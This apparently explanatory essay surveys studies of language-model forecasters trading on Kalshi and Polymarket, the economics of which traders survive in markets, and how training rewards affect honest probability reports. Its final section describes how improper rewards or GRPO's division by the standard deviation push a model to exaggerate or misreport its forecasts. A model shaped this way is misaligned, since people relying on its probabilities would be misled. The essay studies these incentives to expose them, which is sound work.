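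Four newer models traded simulated money for three days, which is far too short to tell skill from luck. Their Polymarket returns ranged from +6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to −10% for Claude Opus 4.6.

### Did the models know anything the market didn't?

In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) separated forecasting skill from trading skill. Every two days from 14 September 2026, they saved web search results for 150 open questions from Kalshi and Polymarket. Once the outcomes were known, they showed the saved results to language models in chronological order and asked for forecasts at each step. The models could not search for anything newer.

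This precaution matters for any backtest. When Tao and colleagues repeated some of the searches after the events, the results practically revealed the answer for up to 92% of questions, even when they filtered by publication date. With those results, Gemini 3.8 Flash achieved a Brier score as low as 0.080, far better than the market's.

Tao and colleagues ranked four models, all of which did worse than the market when given the saved evidence. They also simulated staking $1 on the model's side whenever its forecast differed from the price by more than 5 points. The simulation deducted half the bid–ask spread and Kalshi's taker fee from each trade. Returns are in cents per dollar.

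| Forecaster | Brier score | Sold at the next forecast | Held to settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.217 | −13.8 | −5.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.244 | −12.4 | −3.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.218 | −12.7 | −3.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.220 | −10.9 | −5.4 |
| Market price | 0.176 | – | – |

The least accurate model lost the least when it held its positions, but each model's loss is uncertain by more than 20 cents in either direction. Tao and colleagues attribute the larger losses from selling early to prices moving away from the models' forecasts. Trading costs probably matter too, since Kalshi's fees alone would take about 7 cents per dollar from someone who bought and sold a 50-cent contract.

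Blending the forecasts with the price gives a cleaner test. As explained earlier, a trader who buys p − q contracts at fixed prices profits on average only if moving the price slightly towards the trader's forecasts would make it more accurate. A blend with 80% weight on the price and 20% on the models' average forecast scored 0.179, slightly worse than the price alone. This score and that of an equal blend imply that buying p − q contracts on the models' average forecast would have lost about half a cent per question at the last forecast before each event. Over all forecasts, it would have roughly broken even before costs. The models' forecasts seem to have contained very little information that was not already in the price.

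The models' average forecast was as well calibrated as the market but had only about half its resolution. Among the forecasts that trailed the market most, missing public information accounted for nearly three times as much of the gap as misreading it, according to a language model that Tao and colleagues used as a judge. The models could also beat the market when they had better information. One question was whether a new release would get an average review score above 90. When the reviews appeared, all the models raised their forecasts sharply and correctly, while the market stayed below 50%.

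In a separate test, Gemini 3.8 Flash saw the market's quotes and chose its own trades. Its forecasts moved about halfway toward the market price, so a forecast that would have been 70% without the quotes became about 60% when the price was 50 cents. It seldom copied the price, and its forecasts usually stayed on the same side of it. Its Brier score improved by 0.018 but was still 0.010 worse than the market's, and it made no significant profit.

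This improvement is weak evidence that the model relied on other traders at the right times. Because the Brier score squares errors, even moving every forecast halfway to the price would close at least half of the original 0.028 gap.

### When less accurate forecasts make money

Some stronger models appear to predict more accurately than the market, but they don't always profit. Prophet Arena, a live benchmark that Qingchuan Yang and co-authors introduced in 2025, turns AI forecasts into trades. Gu and colleagues report that every agent on the leaderboard lost money, although several were more accurate than the market. They cite *The Losing Winner*, by Youwon Jang and co-authors (2025), as another example of an AI agent that predicted well but earned poor returns.

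Gu and colleagues ran their own test on 94,453 forecasts by 18 models on Kalshi and Polymarket events. They simulated the Brier version of "proper" betting and split each return into the two parts described earlier, accuracy and disagreement with the price. These are the results for five of the best performers, in cents per dollar spent. Letters mark different prompts for the same model.

| Model | From accuracy | From disagreement | Total return |
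|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (B) | +11.7 | +27.2 | +38.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | +12.3 | +16.7 | +29.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +10.9 | +15.9 | +26.7 |
| GPT-5.5 (B) | −15.4 | +32.2 | +16.8 |
| GPT-5.5 (C) | −15.6 | +22.9 | +7.3 |

GPT-5.5 (B) made money even though it was probably less accurate than the market, so its disagreements with the market price contained some information that the price lacked. Most of the 18 models lost money.

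The simulation used recorded buying and selling prices but assumed that trades would not move them. This assumption matters most for the models that were less accurate than the market. In an automated market maker built on the Brier score, price impact would cancel every amount in the disagreement column. The top three models would still profit, but both versions of GPT-5.5 would lose about 15 cents in the same units.

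The two tests used different models, questions and evidence, which may explain why three models were more accurate than the market in Gu and colleagues' data but none were in ForecastGym. ForecastGym excluded contracts that started below 10 cents or above 90, and gave every model the same search results. Changing the search provider alone shifted Gemini 3.8 Flash's Brier score by up to 0.043, far more than the 0.003 to 0.008 by which the three models beat the market.

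### The same forecasts with different stakes

How much to bet could matter more than which model makes the forecasts. When Gu and colleagues applied full Kelly betting to the five models' forecasts, four of the models lost almost everything. The fifth, GPT-5.6 Sol, gained more than 1,200%, but that figure is so uncertain that it means little. A full Kelly bettor that is certain of an outcome bets all its money on it, so it loses everything if it is wrong.

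They also built four artificial forecasters that had identical Brier scores but disagreed with real market prices in different patterns. When all four were more accurate than the market by the same margin, Brier-based stakes returned between 38% and 49%. When they were less accurate by that margin, the losses ranged from 30% to 77%. The forecasters that usually stayed close to the price had the largest gains and the largest losses. Profit therefore depends on where a forecaster is right as well as on its overall accuracy.

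Gu and colleagues tested their method with real money by giving $200 to a trading agent built on Gemini 3, which traded on Kalshi for 26 days in April and May 2026. It finished with $360.67, a return of 80%. Without its three best and three worst trades, the return was 24%, so a handful of trades produced most of the profit. Only 236 of its 396 orders were filled, and it paid $26 in fees. The agent picked the winning side just 50.9% of the time.

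According to the profit decomposition, about 72 percentage points of the 80% return came from accuracy and 8 from disagreement. But the agent used the momentum strategy, which adjusts its position as prices change, so some of this accuracy may have been about later prices rather than outcomes. The trial also can't show whether the strategy would work with larger orders, which would move prices more.

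In Prediction Arena, by contrast, Gemini 3 Pro lost 30.5% on Kalshi while choosing its own stakes in markets that were mostly about the weather. In the pilot, a fixed rule set the stakes, and a filter removed ambiguous contracts and types of question that language models are known to forecast badly. The comparison does not prove that staking and selection caused the different results, because the pilot was tiny and the markets and dates also differed. Still, it shows that a single trading return is weak evidence of a model's forecasting ability.

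### Bots against professional forecasters

Metaculus uses relative scores instead of prices and stakes, which preserves the incentive to forecast honestly under the conditions described earlier. It has run regular tournaments for AI bots since 2024, now called FutureEval, and has compared a team of the best bots with a team of professional forecasters on the same questions. The comparison subtracts the professionals' logarithmic score from the bots' and multiplies the result by 100, so a negative number means the professionals did better.

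| Quarter | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |

A score of −20 means that the professionals typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 22% higher than the bots did, such as 61% instead of 50%. The difference could plausibly be due to chance in the second of these quarters, but not in the others. The bots used models that are now well out of date, so these results are weak evidence of whether today's bots would lose.

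Metaculus's reviews of these tournaments found that a bot's success depended most on its underlying language model. Metaculus's own simple template bots placed near the top. This suggests that bots won mainly by forecasting the questions better, rather than by anticipating other bots' forecasts.

The prize rules gave bot makers some reason to think about their rivals. Metaculus squared each entrant's total score, counted negative totals as zero, and divided the prize money in proportion to the results. Squaring rewards more variable scores. Suppose a bot's expected total is 100 points, with a standard deviation of 50. If exaggerating its forecasts lowers the expected total to 95 but raises the standard deviation to 100, its average squared score rises from about 12,500 to about 18,200. Bot makers could have exploited this without modelling any particular rival, but there is no sign in the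 reviews that they did.

### Did any AI trader model its rivals?

None of these tests shows that an AI trader profited by modeling other traders. In Prediction Arena, the instructions suggested trading on price movements instead of holding positions until they settled, but the positions the models closed early generally did worse than those they held. In ForecastGym, selling at the next forecast lost money, so the models showed no ability to predict short-term price changes.

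Gu and colleagues' live pilot is the most plausible case of an agent exploiting its rivals, because its strategy profits when prices move towards the agent's forecasts. However, the researchers wrote that strategy, and the language model only forecast the outcome. A forecaster who reacts to news before the market does will also predict the next price, without knowing anything about the other traders.

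The automated accounts that earned $133 million in Della Vedova's data are perhaps more likely to have modelled their rivals. A bot that posts offers can profit only if it sets prices that other traders will accept and avoids selling to those who know more. But trading records don't show how the bots decided what to do, and a simple program that offers to both buy and sell could have made many of the same trades.

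## Does an advantage from exploiting rivals last?

A trader who profits from other people's mistakes needs those people to keep making them and to have money left to bet. In a zero-sum market, the winners as a group cannot take out more than the losers bring in. If nobody new arrives, the losers eventually run out of money, leave or learn, and the profits end. The money usually ends up with the most accurate traders, with important exceptions.

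### How betting moves the money

In 1964 the economist Paul Cootner argued that traders who forecast better than average would accumulate wealth, and that their growing influence would bring prices closer to true values. Economists call this the market selection hypothesis. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) surveys attempts to prove it and concludes that it holds only under certain conditions.

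Suppose Carl and Ben are Kelly bettors who start with $100 each and bet on a long series of independent events, each with a 60% chance of happening. Carl correctly estimates each chance at 60%, while Ben always estimates it at 50%. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that, if Kelly bettors ignore their own effect on the price, the price that balances their trades is the average of their beliefs, weighted by wealth. Carl and Ben start with equal wealth, so the first price is 55 cents.

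If the event happens, Carl's wealth is multiplied by 0.6/0.55 and Ben's by 0.5/0.55, so the ratio of Carl's wealth to Ben's is multiplied by 1.2. If it doesn't happen, the ratio is multiplied by 0.8. The logarithm of the ratio therefore grows by an average of

0.6 ln(1.2) + 0.4 ln(0.8) ≈ 0.020

per event, whatever the price. This is the KL divergence between the truth and Ben's belief. After 100 events, Carl typically has e^2.01, or about 7.5, times as much money as Ben.

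| | Before the first event | After 100 events, typically |
|---|---|---|
| Carl's wealth | $100 | $176 |
| Ben's wealth | $100 | $24 |
| Price | 55.0 cents | 58.8 cents |
| Carl's expected profit on the next event | $1.01 | $0.10 |

Carl's forecast is as good as before, but he has little left to win because he already has most of the money and the price is close to his belief. Luck can delay this. Ben has an 18% chance of being ahead after 100 events, but less than a 0.1% chance after 1,000.

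Beygelzimer and colleagues also prove that if a trader starts with a share w of all the money, the market's total logarithmic score can never fall more than ln(1/w) behind that trader's, however many events there are. For Carl, who starts with half, the limit is 0.69. In one of their simulations, 100 Kelly bettors started with beliefs scattered at random between 0 and 100% and never changed them. After 15 events, of which 10 had happened, most of the wealth belonged to traders who believed the chance was around two-thirds, and this shift in wealth had moved the price toward that figure.

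### When the losers learn

Ben might also learn. Suppose he starts by treating every value of the chance as equally likely and updates his belief after each event. After 1,000 events, Carl would typically have about 20 times as much money as Ben, compared with more than 500 million times as much if Ben never learned.

Carl has little to fear from a rival who learns. Once Ben also believes the probability is 60%, they stop trading and Carl keeps his winnings. An agent that has learned only about its rivals is in more danger. For example, the agent that subtracts two points from every longshot's price keeps selling longshots after the crowd has corrected its bias, so other traders can now exploit it. If it bets by the Kelly formula, it will typically have 27% of its wealth left after 100 bets against longshots correctly priced at 3 cents.

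### When the accurate trader goes broke

An accurate trader can still lose money by choosing bad stakes. Suppose Carl still believes the probability is 60% but gets greedy and spends 75% of his wealth on yes contracts and 25% on no contracts. He does exactly as well as a Kelly bettor who believes 75%, which is further from the truth than Ben's 50%, so in the long run Ben takes nearly all of Carl's money.

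According to Sandroni's *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (2000), Blume and Easley proved in 1992 that if all traders save in the same way, those who maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth end up with everything. If no trader does this, the most accurate forecasters may not win. Sandroni shows that the most accurate forecasters do win when traders choose how much to save and care equally about the future. Blume and Easley's *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (2006) extends this result to any economy with complete markets, where people can trade a contract on every possible outcome. In such an economy, attitudes to risk do not affect who survives. But traders in these later models plan their saving and betting over an endless future, so the 1992 result is probably a better guide to a trading program with a fixed staking rule.

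Even in complete markets, a patient trader can outlast a more accurate one. In *The Market Organism*, Blume and Easley (2006) give each trader a survival index, which is the logarithm of the trader's discount factor (how much the trader values the next period relative to this one) minus the KL divergence between the truth and the trader's belief. Any trader whose index is below the highest eventually loses their whole share of the wealth. In our example, if Carl spends 4% of his wealth after each event and Ben spends 1%, Ben gains about 0.031 per event in log wealth relative to Carl by saving more and loses 0.020 by betting, so Ben outlasts Carl.

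In incomplete markets, wrong beliefs can encourage saving. Blume and Easley describe optimists who push an asset's price so high that rational traders prefer to spend their money now. The optimists save more and end up with the wealth.

Selection can also make a price less accurate. Suppose the true chance is 60% and two equally rich Kelly bettors believe 50% and 70%. The opening price is 60 cents, which is correct. But the 50% bettor's belief is very slightly closer to the truth in KL divergence, so that bettor eventually ends up with almost all the money and the price settles at 50 cents. This would take tens of thousands of events, and until then the price would swing between 50 and 70 cents as luck moved money between the two bettors.

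Dindo and Massari (2020), in *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies*, point out that selecting the most accurate trader in this way destroys the benefit of averaging opposite errors. They study markets where some traders' beliefs depend partly on the market consensus. In the example, half-Kelly betting is enough to keep both traders in the market, because each gives some weight to the other's opinion. If the 50% trader gets nearly all the money, the price approaches 50 cents and the 70% trader bets as if the chance were 60%, which is correct. The same happens in reverse if the 70% trader gets ahead, so the price keeps moving around 60 cents.

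### Trying to finish richer than a rival

A trader's goal of finishing richer than one particular rival is compatible with ordinary Kelly stakes in betting, although this kind of goal encourages misreporting in tournaments. In *Competitive Optimality of Logarithmic Investment* (2011, a reprint of a 1980 paper), Bell and Cover consider two investors who start with equal wealth and may each take a fair gamble before investing.

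In Bell and Cover's solution, Carl first exchanges his dollar for a random amount between $0 and $2, with every amount equally likely, and then bets by the Kelly formula. Without this initial gamble, a rival could exchange his dollar for a 99% chance of $1.01 and a 1% chance of nothing, copy Carl's bets, and finish slightly ahead nearly every time.

The proof relies on a property of Kelly betting. If Carl is right that the chance is 60% and a rival spends a fraction a of his wealth on yes contracts and the rest on no, the rival's wealth relative to Carl's is multiplied by a/0.6 if the event happens and (1 − a)/0.4 if it does not. On average, that is

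0.6 × a/0.6 + 0.4 × (1 − a)/0.4 = 1,

whatever a is. No bet can raise the average ratio above 1, even if the rival designs it specifically to beat Carl. If the ratio turns out to be v before Carl's random amount is included, the rival finishes ahead only if that amount is below v, which has a probability of at most v/2. Since v averages at most 1, the rival wins at most half the time.

*Game-Theoretic Optimal Portfolios* (Bell and Cover, 1988) extends this to many rounds and many ways of rewarding relative wealth. *Relative growth optimal strategies in an asset market game* (Drokin and Zhitlukhin, 2019) proves that a single strategy is optimal for growing one's share of wealth in a more general market where investors compete for the payoffs of several assets.

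These guarantees hold against any rival, so a trader may be able to do better against one known to be weak. In *The Growth of Relative Wealth and the Kelly Criterion*, Lo, Orr and Zhang (2018) work out the best stakes for an investor who knows how a rival will bet and wants to maximise their expected share of the pair's combined wealth. If Ben splits his money equally between yes and no, their formula tells Carl to put 56% on yes if he has nine-tenths of the money, 60% if he has half, and 70% if he has only a quarter. Carl bets more like Ben when he is richer, to protect his lead, and takes more risk when he is poorer, to catch up. But compared with Kelly betting, knowing Ben's strategy raises Carl's expected share after one event by only about 0.2 percentage points at most in these three cases.

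### Under-reacting on purpose

*Strategically biased learning in market interactions* (Bottazzi and Giachini, 2022) seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that a trader should sometimes choose to learn badly. Its two traders start by giving equal weight to two theories, that an event has a 30% chance or an 80% chance, so each forecasts 55%. Before trading begins, each chooses how strongly to react to evidence. After the event happens once, a trader who follows Bayes' rule raises its forecast to 66%, while one who strongly under-reacts moves only a tenth as far, to 56%.

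If both traders choose the same way of learning, they always agree and have no reason to trade. If one follows Bayes' rule and the other under-reacts strongly, both expect to gain, by 0.177 and 0.171 in units of log consumption. In equilibrium, the traders therefore either choose different ways of learning or choose randomly between the two with almost equal probabilities. Each trader's best choice depends on its rival, but the aim is to disagree with the rival rather than predict its actions.

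However, each trader calculates its expected gain using its own beliefs, including any it has deliberately biased, so believing that the other trader is wrong raises its expected gain. Their actual gains can never add up to more than zero, because the total to be shared is fixed and both traders have logarithmic utility.

Bottazzi and Giachini also simulated the traders' actual returns. When the true chance was 35% or 75%, strong under-reaction cost the trader money because its forecasts stayed poor for a long time. When the true chance was 50%, under-reaction paid. Neither theory was right, and the under-reacting trader stayed closer to 50% while Bayes' rule led the other trader towards the 30% theory. So under-reaction made money when it happened to make forecasts more accurate.

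### Populations of trading rules

Simulated markets can show what happens when many traders adopt whatever has been working. In the Santa Fe artificial stock market, each trader keeps 100 forecasting rules, uses the more accurate ones more often and regularly replaces the worst. Some rules, called fundamental, compare the price with an estimate of what the stock is worth, and others, called technical, look for trends in past prices.

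Joshi, Parker and Bedau, in *A Prisoner's Dilemma Causes Technical Trading*, let some traders use both technical and fundamental rules and restricted others to fundamental ones. They ran each combination 45 times, with 300,000 periods per run. One trader's average final wealth, in tens of thousands, was as follows.

| | All 25 others can use technical rules | None of the others can |
|---|---|---|
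| This trader can use technical rules | 113 | 154 |
| This trader cannot | 97 | 137 |

A trader always did better with technical rules than without them, but everyone was poorer when everyone had them. Traders following the same trends produced bubbles and crashes, roughly doubled the variability of prices and made everyone's forecasts worse. The advantage over traders without technical rules therefore lasted, but it no longer made up for this damage. Everyone could end up poorer because the traders also earned dividends and interest, so the market was not zero-sum.

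A lone trend follower was also using real information about future prices, not just exploiting other traders. Dividends in this market rose and fell gradually, so past prices contained some of that information. Joshi and colleagues also chose a learning speed at which they knew technical trading would flourish.

*Survival of the Chartist* (Bloembergen, Hennes et al., 2015) used a simulation to test whether trend followers, or chartists, could survive alongside traders who knew future dividends for either three or nine periods. Other traders just traded around the current price. Strategies that earned more than average became more common, and the final mix depended on what the information cost.

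| Cost of information | Knows nine periods | Knows three periods | Chartists | Trades around the current price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 93% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| Same price for any amount | 39% | 0% | 34% | 27% |
| Rises in proportion to the amount | 21% | 10% | 33% | 36% |
| Rises faster than the amount | 22% | 15% | 28% | 35% |

When information was free, the informed traders drove out everyone else. When it was costly, chartists survived by inferring some of it from the price for free. They depended on the informed traders, and did much worse when Bloembergen and colleagues added errors to those traders' estimates, which made the trends harder to read. The chartists were learning about the asset from rivals' trades, like the dealer who forecasts an election from customers' orders.

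### Why prices stay a little wrong

The result for costly information fits an argument in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980). If prices already reflected all information, nobody could profit from gathering it, so nobody would, and prices would then not reflect it. When information is costly, prices must therefore stay inaccurate enough for the traders who gather it to recover their costs.

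Kyle's model, extended to several insiders with the same information, illustrates the amounts involved. Suppose it costs $90 to learn what an asset is worth, and traders keep buying this information as long as doing so is profitable. The asset's value again has a standard deviation of $10.

| Standard deviation of noise traders' orders | Traders who buy the information | Average profit of each, before the $90 | Typical price error |
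|---|---|---|---|
| 100 units | 4 | $100 | $4.50 |
| 50 units | 2 | $118 | $5.80 |
| None | 0 | – | $10.00 |

As noise traders leave, informed traders leave too, and the price becomes less accurate. Noise can also affect which traders survive. Blume and Easley's survey describes a model from Mailath and Sandroni's *Market Selection and Asymmetric Information* (2000) in which survival depends on both the quality of a trader's information and the amount of noise. It also cites a 2005 model by Emanuela Sciubba in which uninformed traders survive if informed traders have to pay for their information.

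Siemroth (2014), in *Why prediction markets work*, argues that richer traders have more to gain from good information because they can bet more on it. This would strengthen market selection at first, since winners would have more reason to study the outcome. But a trader who has already won most of the money has few people left to bet against, however much it learns.

### New money and new competitors

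A steady supply of newcomers can sustain the profits. Suppose Carl withdraws his winnings and always bets with $100, while new traders who share Ben's belief replace whatever Ben loses. Carl then expects to make about $1 per event for as long as newcomers replace that amount, which is only about 1% of Ben's bankroll.

Competition can end these profits even if the newcomers never learn. If nine traders with $100 each shared Carl's belief, the price would be 59 cents and each trader would expect to make only about 4 cents per event. An exploit therefore lasts longest when many newcomers make the same mistake and few competitors have noticed it, or when the mistake is hard to correct.

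Knowing a common beginner's mistake is useful for longer than knowing one rival's habits, because the rival may go broke or change. Kalshi traders' tendency to buy too much Yes, for example, could outlast any particular trader.

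## Which training reward yields a predictor that reports what it believes?

When a language model is trained to forecast, rewarding it with a proper score on outcomes makes an honest forecast its best answer, as long as the forecast can't affect the outcome. Most other rewards don't, and a common training algorithm can distort the incentive to be honest even when the reward is sound.

The outsider in the mayoral race has a 3% chance of winning, and the outsider's contract costs 5 cents. A model that knew both numbers would earn the most under each reward by reporting the following.

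| Reward | Best report | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Brier or log score on the outcome | 3% | Single outcomes are mostly luck, so learning is slow |
| Closeness to the market price | 5% | The model copies the crowd's errors |
| Profit from one contract at a fixed price | Anything below 5% | The size of the forecast means nothing |
| Profit from p − q contracts at a fixed price | 0% | The model exaggerates as much as it can |
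| Own score minus rivals' average score | 3% | Rivals may see the report and respond |
| Prize for beating a rival who says 5% | Anything below 5% | The report depends on the rival's forecast |

### Scoring forecasts against outcomes

In reinforcement learning for language models, the model writes several answers to the same question, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) used the Brier score as the reward for a 14-billion-parameter model. They trained it on 10,000 resolved Polymarket questions and later added 100,000 generated ones. The model saw news headlines from before a randomly chosen forecast date, but not the outcome. They tested it on 1,265 later questions, measuring calibration error as the average absolute gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies.

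| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| Model after training, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Training made a small model more accurate than o1, a much larger one, but it remained well behind the market.

In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, to find its own evidence. Before each forecast, it could search and read archived news articles and run calculations. After it was trained on 1,028 Polymarket events, its Brier score on 230 later events fell from 0.731 to 0.626. (These scores add up the squared errors for every possible result, so they run from 0 to 2. Giving every result the same probability scored 0.771.) The market still did better here too, typically giving the actual result a probability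 about 1.5 times as high as the trained model did, compared with 2.1 times for the untrained model.

To find out what had improved, Ye and colleagues saved the articles the model found before and after training, and gave both sets to both versions. With the same articles, the trained version's Brier score was about 0.06 better than the untrained version's. Using the trained version's articles instead of the untrained version's improved the score by only about 0.015. More than half of the 0.06 gain remained when neither version saw any articles. The model had therefore mostly learned to choose better probabilities, even when it had no articles.

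### Five honest scores, five different forecasters

All strictly proper scores have the same best answer, but a model trained for a limited time may not reach it. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one 120-billion-parameter model with five such scores on 7,076 questions about news events, then tested them on 965 others.

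Each score can be treated as a set of small trades. A forecast of 60% is an order to buy contracts at every price up to 60 cents, and the scoring rule determines how many are for sale at each price. The Brier score offers the same number at every price, like the linear automated market maker described earlier. The logarithmic score offers more near 0 and 100 cents. A score called Beta(8,8) offers about 110,000 times as many at 50 cents as at 5, so a model's score barely changes if it forecasts 1% instead of 5%. Beta(2,8) offers most of its contracts at fairly low prices. A reward for the profit from one contract is the extreme case, with everything for sale at a single price, so all forecasts on the same side of that price earn the same reward.

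| Training reward | Brier score | Log score | Calibration error | Average length of answer (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | −0.513 | 0.043 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.165 | −0.519 | 0.057 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | −0.527 | 0.054 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | −0.522 | 0.045 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | −0.554 | 0.095 | 2,692 |
| None (untrained) | 0.186 | −0.559 | 0.110 | 663 |

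The clearest difference is that the Beta(8,8) model was poorly calibrated. That fits the trading picture, because only 28.5% of the test events happened, so many good forecasts were low, and this score gives little incentive to be precise at low probabilities. The other four models are too close to rank from the single full comparison that Turtel and colleagues ran. When they repeated the logarithmic and Brier runs with three random seeds, the small differences in accuracy depended on the seed. Across seeds, though, the model trained on the logarithmic score gave more consistent forecasts when asked the same question again, while the one trained on the Brier score drew more information from the evidence.

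Implementation details can also weaken the incentive to be honest. Developers often limit the logarithmic score so that a forecast of zero does not produce an infinite loss if the event happens. Ye and colleagues point out that the score is then no longer proper. If the score treats any probability below 0.1% as 0.1%, a model that believes an event has a 0.05% chance does slightly better on average by reporting zero. This distortion is tiny, but another common adjustment causes a much larger one.

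### How dividing by the spread rewards exaggeration

Many developers use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It compares each answer with the other answers that the model gave to the same question:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Subtracting the average reward preserves the incentive to report honestly, as relative scoring does, because an answer cannot improve its own score by changing the rewards of the others. The average includes the answer's own reward, but this only shrinks every advantage by the same proportion.

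Dividing by the standard deviation can favor exaggerated forecasts. Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening, the model gives two answers, 60% and 90%, and the reward is the negative Brier score. The table shows the advantage of the exaggerated answer, 90%.

| | If the event happens | If it does not | On average |
|---|---|---|---|
| After subtracting the group's average | +0.075 | −0.225 | −0.045 |
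| After also dividing by the standard deviation | +1 | −1 | +0.2 |

Without the division, the model learns to avoid answering 90%, because that answer loses three times as much reward when it is wrong as it gains when it is right. The division makes the gain and the loss equal, so all that matters is how often each answer comes closer to the outcome, and 90% comes closer 60% of the time. Ana exaggerated for the same reason, since only the better score won a prize, but the model is competing against its own other answers.

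Bigger groups retain some information about the size of each error, but the problem remains. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, explained it for yes-or-no events, and Ye and colleagues extended the theory to events with more possible results. In large groups, the division has the same effect as replacing the probability of each result with

probability of the result / spread of the rewards when that result occurs,

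rescaled so that the new probabilities add up to 1. If the model's answers cluster around 60%, their rewards vary about 1.5 times as much when the event does not happen as when it does. The true odds of 1.5 to 1 therefore become 2.25 to 1, and the model learns to say 69%. Once its answers cluster around 69%, the same calculation gives 77%, and the forecasts keep rising. Only events with a 50% chance escape this drift. With more than two results, the division can also flatten a forecast or move probability from one result to another.

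Three studies compared training with and without the division.

| Study | Measure | With division | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bereket and Leskovec, simulated events | Calibration error | 0.239 | 0.002 |
| Bereket and Leskovec, gene experiments | Calibration error | 0.292 | 0.036 |
| Turtel and colleagues, Polymarket questions | Forecasts below 10% or above 90% | 39.3% | 7.9% |
| Ye and colleagues, Brier reward | Brier score, 0 to 2 | 0.763 | 0.673 |
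| Ye and colleagues, logarithmic reward | Brier score, 0 to 2 | 0.779 | 0.687 |

The simulated events give the cleanest evidence because their true probabilities were known. With the division, the model ended up predicting 99% for every type of event whose true probability was above 50%, and 1% for every type below 50%.

In the experiments by Ye and colleagues, training with the division left the model less accurate than the untrained version, which scored 0.731. About half of the difference in the Brier-reward runs came from answers with no usable forecast, which received the worst possible score. But the difference was just as large in the two logarithmic runs, where unusable answers were rare. The model's top choice was right about equally often with and without the division, so a developer who checked only that would miss the problem.

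Removing the division sometimes made Turtel and colleagues' model switch between English and Chinese or write gibberish, so they had to add penalties for both.

Developers could also subtract the score of an outside rival, such as the market, from the model's reward. This would not affect group-based training, because every answer to the same question would lose the same amount and the subtraction would cancel out. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) lists the rewards used in recent training methods, and none depends on rank or on other forecasters' scores. Dividing by the standard deviation may therefore be the closest developers have come to training forecasters on rank, though they did not intend it.

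### Training on the market price

Outcomes are noisy training targets. If a candidate has a 60% chance of winning, the result (0% or 100%) is 60 or 40 points away from that probability, while a market price is usually much closer. Prices are also available before the event. Xu and colleagues describe training on prices instead of outcomes as accepting bias in exchange for lower variance, since prices can reflect thin trading, herding and traders' mistakes.

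The noise in outcomes averages out with enough examples, but a shared pricing error does not. Suppose a model estimates an event's chance from the average outcome of similar past cases. If the true chance is 3% and the price is always 5 cents, outcomes give the better estimate, on average, after about 70 cases. If the true chance is 60% and the price is always off by the same 2 points, it takes about 600 cases. Prices are most useful when there are few comparable past cases.

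Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, trained small models to match the prices of 512 heavily traded Polymarket contracts, using short news summaries. The reward was the expected logarithmic score, calculated as if the market price were the true probability. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, improved from −1.66 to −0.42, while the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored −0.62 without this training.

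However, the test also measured closeness to prices. Even if the outsider's true chance was 3%, a model that predicted 3% would have scored worse than one that predicted 5%. The result shows that a small model can learn to predict what Polymarket traders think, and so model its rivals. Whether it also became better at predicting events is unknown.

Levy also tried training on outcomes, and the models ended up predicting 50% for everything. In a simulation, Levy used maths problems whose answers lay between 25 and 75 and treated each answer as a percentage probability. Models trained on the exact number got about 75% of the problems right. Those trained only on a random yes or no, drawn with that probability, got about 65%, no better than the 67.5% for models that learned only the correct answer format.

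Levy concluded that probabilities make much better targets than outcomes, but the comparison was unfair to outcomes because Levy's version of GRPO divided by the standard deviation. This division rewards exaggeration when the target is an outcome. When the target is a price, all answers to a question are scored against the same fixed number, so the division only changes how much weight that question gets. Levy acknowledged in a note added in October 2026 that this weakens the results for outcomes. The division may not explain all of those results, since it normally pushes forecasts away from 50%, but the successful training runs without it show that models can learn from outcomes.

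In *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) recommend training on both the market price and the outcome, because a model that learns only from prices will struggle to beat the market. Combining the two reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. If the Brier scores against the price and the outcome count equally, the best report for the outsider is 4%.

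### Training on profit

*Trading-R1* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) comes close to training a language model on profit. It uses 100,000 examples covering 14 stocks over 18 months. The model writes an investment report that ends with one of five ratings, from Strong Sell to Strong Buy. Training first rewards a clear structure, then claims backed by quotations, and finally ratings that match labels based on market results, adjusted for each stock's volatility. Xiao and colleagues report that the model earned better risk-adjusted returns than other language models on six stocks and funds.

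A rating doesn't reveal what the model expects, though it may be all a trader needs. "Buy" could mean a likely small gain or an unlikely large one, and nobody can check its calibration without a probability. The label also doesn't distinguish a model that understands the company from one that anticipates other traders. The written report only partly solves these problems. Xiao and colleagues trained the model on reports that argued for ratings consistent with the labels, so it may have learned to argue well for a rating without stating its uncertainty.

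A developer could ask for probabilities and reward the profit from trading on them. As the table at the start shows, this doesn't work when the model knows the price, because it can exaggerate without losing money. Hiding the price until the model has committed to a forecast would solve this problem if prices were random numbers. The model would not know which trades its forecast would trigger, so it would do best by reporting what it believes.

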